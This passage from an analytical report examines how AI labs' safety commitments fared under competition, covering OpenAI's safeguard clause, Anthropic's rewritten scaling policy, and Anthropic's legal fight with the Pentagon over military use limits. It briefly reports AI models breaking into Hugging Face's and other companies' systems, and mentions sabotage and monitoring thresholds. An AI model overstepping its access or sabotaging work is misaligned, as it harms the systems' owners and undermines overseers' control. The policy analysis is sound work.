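A lab also has good reasons not to be the first to invoke a clause that lets it weaken its safeguards when a rival is less careful. It would have to tell customers and regulators that its safeguards were now weaker. Williams and colleagues add a legal risk, because a company that has recognised a danger and protected against it cannot easily claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. In some jurisdictions, courts also hold several companies liable for the same injury even if precautions by any one of them would not have prevented it.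 Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working in several asbestos mines. These drawbacks make a lab less likely to announce a reduction, but they also give a lab under pressure a reason to prefer less public ways of weakening its safeguards.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in the summer of 2026 and did not argue that other labs' carelessness entitled it to do less. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused some training, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra*. But this was a weak test of the clause because the pressure came largely from OpenAI's own failures. Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a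 company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI needed to show that it could control what it was building.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed a different approach to careless rivals. In a post reported on 1 December, they called for industry-wide capability thresholds that no developer could pass without first showing adequate safeguards. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they argued that common standards would keep careful developers from losing out to less careful ones. They also wrote that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. Until such standards exist, the April 2025 clause remains OpenAI's published policy on rivals that do not share its safeguards.

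## Why did Anthropic give up its promise to pause?

OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its safeguards under certain conditions. Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the central promise, which was to stop training and releasing models if its safeguards fell behind what those models could do. Anthropic had made that promise for more than two years. The policy was the first framework of its kind from any lab, and many companies modelled theirs on it.

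### A promise with a footnote

The first version took effect on 19 September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of dangerous ability with the protections Anthropic had to have ready at each one. If a model was about to reach a level before that level's protections were ready, Anthropic would pause.

Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for GovAI by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", which would not have included a competitor having weak filters. Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help to stop them.

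Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, made the exception much easier to meet. Anthropic could now lower its protections if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, even if nobody was facing a catastrophe. If it did, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger. The exception was still in a footnote, and Anthropic still described the policy in its opening lines as a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection.

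Anthropic also relaxed some of its testing rules in 2024. It allowed six months between full assessments instead of three, because it had found that the shorter interval led it to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It tightened the policy elsewhere by adding a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

The change of 14 May 2025 was harder to defend. Anthropic was about to use ASL-3, its third level of protection, for the first time, on Claude Opus 4. Until then, the only insiders its security standard had explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's filters) than from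 theft.

That may be correct, but a lab invites suspicion when it narrows a standard in the month it has to meet it. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite, has said that people disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, and that protecting against them in the time available would have been unrealistic. If the old wording did cover them, Anthropic avoided a choice between delaying Opus 4 and breaking its policy by narrowing the standard.

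### What version 3.0 asks of Anthropic and of everyone else

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic divided its old commitments into things it will do regardless of its rivals' actions and things it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. The table summarises the division in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

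| What an AI system can do | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including filters, access checks and security controls | Show that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
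| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections of that strength to more kinds of request, and tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon | Show the same for well-funded teams, which probably requires security close to RAND's Security Level 4 |
| Carry out sabotage in a sensitive setting, such as inside an AI lab | Report on the system's abilities and behaviour, the monitoring, and the level of risk | Show that the system will not do this in a way that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
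| Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, run ambitious security projects, test the models' alignment and publish the findings | Show that state-backed users, thieves, malicious employees and the AI itself are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to reach, on its own, roughly Level 4 security as defined by RAND, an American research organisation, when its models reached the next level of danger. Level 4 would protect a model's weights from theft by a hostile state.

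Most of what Anthropic still promises to do alone is an activity, such as logging or publishing, while its recommendations for the industry concern results. Anthropic could therefore keep all its own promises while the risk remained high, a situation in which the old policy would have required it to stop. It kept its existing protections, and Williams and Freund stress that the rewrite weakened only future ones.

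The new policy also covers fewer categories of danger. Version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear weapons, and references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals in the policy. The current version still has no threshold for hacking, though Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026.

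In place of the pause, Anthropic now has to publish two kinds of documents. Risk Reports come out every three to six months and cover public models as well as internal ones that meet certain conditions. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it has to explain the comparison with rivals in the report and describe what it did to alert the public. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve. The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. Anthropic publicly grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

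Anthropic has already met one of its safety goals. In February it set out to find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but this was a concrete piece of safety work with a deadline.

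### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic also made three commitments about competitors, which replaced the old escape clause:

- If it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
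- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could add for about what the competitor paid, or less, it will make a significant effort to match it. It will not necessarily delay anything.

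"Highly capable" means past the threshold in the last row of the table. The first two commitments cover races with a clear leader and races in which everyone is careful. Neither covers a close race with one careless competitor, where the old pause promise would have been hardest to keep. The first commitment also limits what Anthropic can lose. If it is three months ahead, it has promised to give up about three months. Similarly, the leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* holds back while a rival catches up.

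The third commitment applies at any level of danger. It is more demanding than it looks because it depends on whether Anthropic could match a competitor's protection at a similar cost, even if that cost is high. If OpenAI's new monitoring, which has an overhead of about 20 percent, proved much better than Anthropic's, Anthropic would have to try to match it if it could do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund think this supports a race to the top, in which rivals raise their standards because one of them does, and they would like other companies to copy the commitment.

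They also point out that Anthropic's old policy began with strong protections, which it could lower if rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and will add more if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what a rival is doing, which will be most of the time, because the default is now to go ahead with weaker protections instead of keeping the strong ones. Karnofsky himself expects fairly little from the commitments about competitors, which he describes as mainly a way to signal intentions.

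### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and began arguing for a rewrite the next month. He says the main reason was what he had learned about the old policy's design. He also says he did not think the risk from current models was high.

Karnofsky's best-known argument is that a careful lab that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. Anthropic makes the same argument in the policy, adding that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Karnofsky also believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by one lab as an opportunity rather than a warning, though he declines to name them.

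His observation does not establish his conclusion that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. In the two-lab example with mild danger, a rival also gains when the other lab is careful alone, earning 60 instead of 50. The dilemma would stop fitting if a rival refused to slow down even when everyone else agreed to. At least one rival's chief, Demis Hassabis, had already said he would probably support a pause by everyone. If Karnofsky is right about the others, waiting for them would fail too, and only a government could slow them down.

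Karnofsky also thought that the strongest protections were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require security against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no way to build that security in time without pausing, possibly for years, or prioritizing it so heavily that the effect would be similar. He cites RAND's view that nobody can currently reach its top standard, Security Level 5. However, the standard that Anthropic turned into a recommendation was Level 4, and RAND's remark does not show that Level 4 is impossible. Karnofsky's argument about Level 4 is that reaching it would take too long while other developers kept going.

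The argument least related to other labs' behaviour is about honesty. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have been forced to stop if its staff found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, so they were under great pressure to find that it had not. They were also under pressure to judge that new protections were on schedule. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and expected it to grow. A lab that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old has a strong motive to interpret a borderline test result favourably.

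Such tests often give borderline results. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger, and more than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks labs will face this uncertainty for a long time, and that a lab that stopped as soon as it arose could not convince anyone else to stop.

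### Trust, alarm and imitation

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break its word. But he argues that it broke promises people had relied on, which makes it harder for labs to trust one another and for governments to trust labs. In his view, a lab has to bear the consequences of withdrawing a promise even when it has a good reason.

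Anthropic's policy had an exception in its footnotes, but people had heard a firmer promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause on its own. But he objects to treating any loosening as dishonourable, because that would make companies afraid to correct policies that do not work.

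Mowshowitz also doubts that the new policy will constrain Anthropic much, since the company can change it at any time. In a second post he calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He cites the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who thinks voluntary self-governance will have largely failed if Anthropic does not follow its own industry-wide recommendations while it is in the lead.

Williams and Freund regret the change because, they argue, a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but went ahead would not have the same effect. They are less worried than some critics because they never thought a pause was likely.

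Karnofsky replies that a lone pause today would make Anthropic look alarmist, help its rivals raise money and recruit, and leave it with less influence, because people listen more to a company that could win the race. This argument is plausible for a pause based on uncertain test results but weaker if the evidence is strong, and Karnofsky agrees that a unilateral pause could someday be right. He has written a private document on the circumstances that would call for one, but he doesn't trust himself to turn them into a rule in advance, so outsiders cannot know what would make Anthropic pause.

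Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic has not followed its own logic far enough. If no lab can be careful alone without falling behind, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation that binds all of them. It could also have made more promises that are easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals. Still, they came to view the policy more favourably as they studied it. They prefer the rewrite to keeping the promise and falling behind, and to keeping it and then using the exception, which would reward Anthropic for arguing that its model added little risk, because the rewrite admits what the company will not do.

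They also worry that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything like Risk Reports. Karnofsky broadly hopes that other labs will adopt similar policies. He believes that no frontier lab would slow down significantly because of a voluntary policy, so little is lost when a lab admits this. The disagreement is mainly about that belief. If he is right, the old promise was giving people false comfort, but if he is wrong about even one lab, the admission removed a real restraint.

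### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The prediction about honesty was soon tested. Under the current policy, the research threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier pace and automation is plausibly the main cause. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the models of 15 July posed little danger but might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

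Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how close the figures were. METR calculated that Anthropic's private numbers implied a factor of 1.97, and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. Still, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself.

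This looks like what Karnofsky predicted. Once the finding no longer required a pause, Anthropic made it early, before the results were beyond doubt. But Anthropic may also have disclosed it for legal reasons, since a company that is selling shares can be sued for hiding something important from investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The temptation to adjust a threshold also remains. In July Anthropic specified that it would not count the threshold as met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if progress without AI would have fallen to half its old speed and AI doubled it back to where it was, Anthropic would not report that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and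 steady progress would not be a sign of that. This aim is reasonable, and the narrower definition is also more convenient for Anthropic.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to what is in the middle column of the table's last row, but not to slowing down. The promise to delay while in the lead applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, and OpenAI and Google both released strong models within days of the announcement. In April Anthropic had added a sentence saying that it might pause even when none of its commitments about competitors applied. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed a training run later in November. That delay therefore appears to have been voluntary under the policy.

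Competition also affects the transparency that was supposed to make up for dropping the pause promise. Anthropic removed material from METR's findings, including forecasts for future models, because the material could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, but it means readers cannot check the forecasts behind the November finding. The July revision also narrowed guaranteed access to the full Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely.

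Another revision may follow. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering changes to keep humans in control of how it develops frontier models.

### Did other labs follow?

Other labs added their escape clauses between February and April 2025, too early to be a response to version 3.0 but a few months after Anthropic broadened its own exception. If Anthropic encouraged its competitors to add these clauses, it probably did so through that earlier change, although there is no direct evidence that any of them copied it.

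The record since February 2026 is mixed. In April, Google tightened its security standard, while OpenAI's new principles left out its old promise to assist a safer rival. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading American labs had weakened their commitments to halt, but that finding covers a longer period, so it cannot show what effect Anthropic's change had. OpenAI's pause in August suggests that at least one competitor still treated stopping as an option. OpenAI's rewritten framework, when it is published, will be better evidence of whether other labs followed Anthropic's example.

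### What competition did to the promise

Anthropic's written promise to pause was always conditional. METR's original description of these policies suggested an exception for when rivals were careless, provided that a company using it told its employees, its board and the government that it was no longer developing AI safely. Many people, including some of Anthropic's own staff, nevertheless believed the company had made something closer to an unconditional pledge.

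The exception does not explain the rewrite, because Anthropic could have kept the policy and used the exception when a rival met its terms. Karnofsky considered this but rejected it because he feared that using the exception would alarm nobody and would teach other labs that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Instead, Anthropic changed the default before any model had forced a decision. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one lab paused for safety while others went ahead with weak protections, had not yet arisen.

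Competition was the main cause, although Karnofsky emphasises design flaws. Anthropic describes the change as a response to a collective action problem. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Most of the design flaws also depend on the presence of rivals. A lab without competitors could spend years building security against hostile states, and it would lose much less by admitting that a model had crossed a threshold.

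A political motive is a less convincing explanation. The Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military uses on the day version 3.0 came out, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. But Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for a year, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand the same week.

Dario Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026) quotes the remark in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, alongside Amodei's view that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's promise is unilateral, but it has no threshold, test or deadline. The promise it replaced would probably have applied within nine months. If the old policy had still been in force on 10 November, Anthropic would have had to slow down, show that a rival was about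 to cross the same line with weaker protections, or find that it had not crossed the line after all.

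## Do limits on military use hold when rivals accept the work?

In the same week of February 2026 that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it kept a different promise that had much more severe immediate consequences for the company. It refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from all federal work, while xAI, OpenAI and Google signed contracts on the terms Anthropic had turned down or similar ones.

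### Limits that gave way earlier

Labs had dropped limits on military work before, under much lighter pressure. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* recounts that Google let its contract expire and published a set of AI Principles. It promised not to develop technology designed to cause harm, or to enable surveillance that violated international norms. The programme continued without Google, as Palantir, a data-analysis company that welcomed defence work, took over. In March 2026 Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reported that the military was using Claude mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System.

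OpenAI's usage policy banned military uses until January 2024, when the company replaced the ban with a narrower rule against using its tools to develop weapons or hurt people. OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission. Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, citing a global competition for leadership in AI that it said democracies should win.

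Both companies loosened their limits without facing an ultimatum, apparently because defence work had become more acceptable in the industry and competitors were taking it. The Pentagon later signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

Of the four labs, Anthropic had the strictest military terms and did the most sensitive work. Until February 2026, Claude was the only model available in the classified systems that the military uses for intelligence, weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Anthropic had so far lost very little by keeping these limits.

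### From a contract clause to a ban

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed, setting out facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both had been in its military usage policy from the start.

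In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei refused mass surveillance on principle, but refused fully autonomous weapons mostly because the technology is not ready. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance may be legal only because the law has not caught up. On weapons, he wrote that fully autonomous systems might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI reliable enough. People usually call both limits red lines, but the one on weapons is closer to temporary than permanent.

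On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. This turned a disagreement with one company into a condition for all of them. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, kept exchanging draft language by email. On 23 February Axios reported that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems.

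Hegseth met Amodei the next day. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If the company refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

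At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

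The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, and that morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here." On 5 March Amodei offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost for as long as the transition took. He also apologised, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), for the tone of an internal post, leaked the day before, in which he had called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Anthropic sued on 9 March, in California and in Washington.

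### What the rivals signed

OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google's contract is classified, but reporters have obtained some of its wording. Much less is public about xAI's contract.

| Lab | Limits on use | What the lab can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the ban | Usage policy forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Enforce the contract, though it cannot see the military's prompts or alter a model once delivered |
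| xAI, February 2026 | "All lawful use", with no exceptions reported | Nothing reported |
| OpenAI, 27 February, amended 2 March | "All lawful purposes", but no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Run its own filters in the cloud, keep cleared staff involved, end the contract |
| Google, late April | "Any lawful government purpose", but the AI "should not be used" for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | No veto, and it must adjust its safety settings when the government asks |

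OpenAI's stated red lines cover everything Anthropic refused and add a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Its contract is narrower, because the clause on weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon directive cited in the contract calls for testing and appropriate human judgment but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published text gives a date for the directive but not in the sentence about human control, so lawyers could argue over whether a later, looser policy would apply.

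The surveillance clause improved within days. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with a list of existing laws, but it probably still allowed the bulk data purchases that worried Amodei. The amendment of 2 March covers commercially purchased data, and the Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. But the amendment prohibits "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, and Anthropic had also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

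OpenAI relies more on technical limits than on wording. It keeps its models in the cloud and off devices such as drones, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. That seems right for a weapon that has to keep working when it loses its connection. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a connected weapon, and OpenAI would depend on its filters and staff to detect this. According to The Next Web, Google's clause names target selection, so on paper it addresses this case more directly.

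Google's terms are otherwise looser than OpenAI's. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, while Google agreed to change its settings at the government's request. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites an anonymous source who said Google has no veto over how the government uses its models. Google's wording, "should not be used", is also weaker than "shall not". Google still turns down some work. In February, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. Google therefore appears to distinguish between building a weapon itself and supplying a general model to people who might build one.

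It is odd that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement, because its stated fear about Anthropic was that a company might interfere with software during a war. OpenAI runs and updates live filters on the Pentagon's requests, while Anthropic could not interfere in that way with a model it had delivered. On the day of the deadline, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) said OpenAI's proposals might meet the same resistance as Anthropic's. One explanation is that the Pentagon cared most about the phrase "all lawful purposes", which OpenAI accepted and Anthropic did not. Zvi Mowshowitz calls that phrase highly unusual for such a contract in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. In his leaked post, Amodei said he thought the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump.

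### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that elected officials, and the people they appoint, should decide how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a danger even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. A commander with two minutes to respond to incoming missiles cannot negotiate with a software company about its terms of service.

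Michael complained that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but a general could reasonably hear it as a demand for a say in operations. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation when speaking to a contractor. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

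In November Michael described the limits much more broadly, telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He asked who supplies the department "besides weapons developers", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His account does not match the court record, in which Anthropic had offered to drop everything except the two restrictions. Amodei's list of what the military already did with Claude includes operational planning and cyber operations.

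Amodei accepts that the military, rather than a private company, makes military decisions. He claims only the right to decide what Anthropic sells. The argument that elected government should make these decisions gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, which nobody in the dispute denied it could do. It gives much weaker support to Hegseth's announcement, under which a company that sells boots to the army could not use Claude in its accounts department. Allowing any "lawful" use also relies heavily on laws written before this technology existed. Congress, the elected body that would update them, was far from passing any limits on military AI in late April, according to Axios.

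The Pentagon's argument is stronger against a group of labs than against one. When Anthropic refuses alone, the government can still buy a comparable model elsewhere. If every capable lab refused the same use, a few executives would in effect decide national policy on it, even if Congress had approved that use.

### Two courts and two laws

The California court ruled first. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures, and on 27 August she found most of them unlawful. She held that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under one of the two laws Hegseth had used, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. It still claimed that it could no longer trust the company, but Lin found that this distrust came mainly from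 Anthropic's public criticism. She ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech and punished the company without giving it a chance to respond.

Some of her evidence came from the government's conduct. Days before he declared Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had threatened to compel its services as essential to national security. Michael kept negotiating after the designation. In April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the NSA and NASA reportedly began deploying it.

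The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the challenge to the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during the war with Iran. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute, unlike the first, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. It also rejected the retaliation claim, because the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and acted only when the company refused a contract term.

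The judges also differed over what Anthropic could do to the military's software. Lin stressed that the company cannot see, change or switch off a model it has delivered. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, stressed the training before delivery. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The two points are compatible. The government went further in California, arguing that Anthropic might secretly build its moral judgments into a model whatever its contract allowed. Lin pointed out that, if so, Anthropic could not have escaped the ban by signing.

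Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, warned that a contractor with safety restrictions would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. The majority's reasoning reaches well beyond Anthropic. National Law Review notes that it could cover ordinary features such as software updates or the ability to cut off a customer who does not pay. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon could probably designate OpenAI for filters the Pentagon now accepts, which weakens OpenAI's position if the two ever disagree about a red line.

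On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling has removed the wider ban on dealing with the company.

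### What refusing cost, and what it brought

The ban threatened far more revenue than the contract was worth. Spread evenly over its two years, the $200 million contract comes to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 percent of the roughly $17 billion Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could remove 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the ban. One partner with a contract worth millions a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

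Most of the feared losses did not visibly occur. The March injunction limited the damage within a month. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic still puts its losses in the billions, but this is the company's own estimate and helps its case in court. The appeals judges were sceptical about the harm and observed that Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. On 19 November the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing so far.

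Contractors often share staff and software between military and civilian work, so National Law Review expects that some will still drop Anthropic's products altogether to be safe. The day after the listing, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. The shares had closed at $97.17 on their first day and were trading around $87 before the market opened on the second. But they had already fallen from a first-day peak of $115.10, so his remarks explain at most part of the drop.

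Anthropic also gained customers. The Decoder reported that users who disliked OpenAI's deal pushed the Claude app to first place in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. But the ranking measures downloads over a short period, and Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses. The quality of its models probably contributed much more to its growth over the rest of the year.

The effect on staff is clearer at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy, according to Fortune (2026). Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google publicly supported Anthropic's position, but signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs. There is no good evidence of how many people Anthropic recruited because of the dispute.

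Anthropic kept its promise while its rivals accepted the work, at the risk of losing billions of dollars. Its refusal is much stronger evidence that such promises can hold than any promise a lab has kept without risking money. Its success in the market made refusing easier. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, and other agencies wanted Mythos badly enough to work with a company the government called a threat. A lab with weaker models, or one that depended on federal contracts, might have had to give in.

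### Willing rivals and a customer who can punish

Two pressures acted on Anthropic at once. Its rivals were ready to take the work, and its customer could hurt it for refusing.

In 2018, almost the only pressure on Google came from rivals willing to do the work. Google lost a contract, Palantir gained one, and Google's other business continued. If the Pentagon had only cancelled Anthropic's agreement in February, Anthropic would have been in the same position, and losing $25 million a quarter would have put little pressure on it. The designation meant Anthropic could lose many customers instead of one, because it also pushed contractors and other agencies to leave.

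The two pressures also reinforce each other. Hegseth could exclude Anthropic because he had other suppliers, as he said at the meeting. He also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude in case he could not do without it. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The justifications do contradict each other, but the threats work well together in bargaining because exclusion works when a good substitute exists and compulsion is available when none does.

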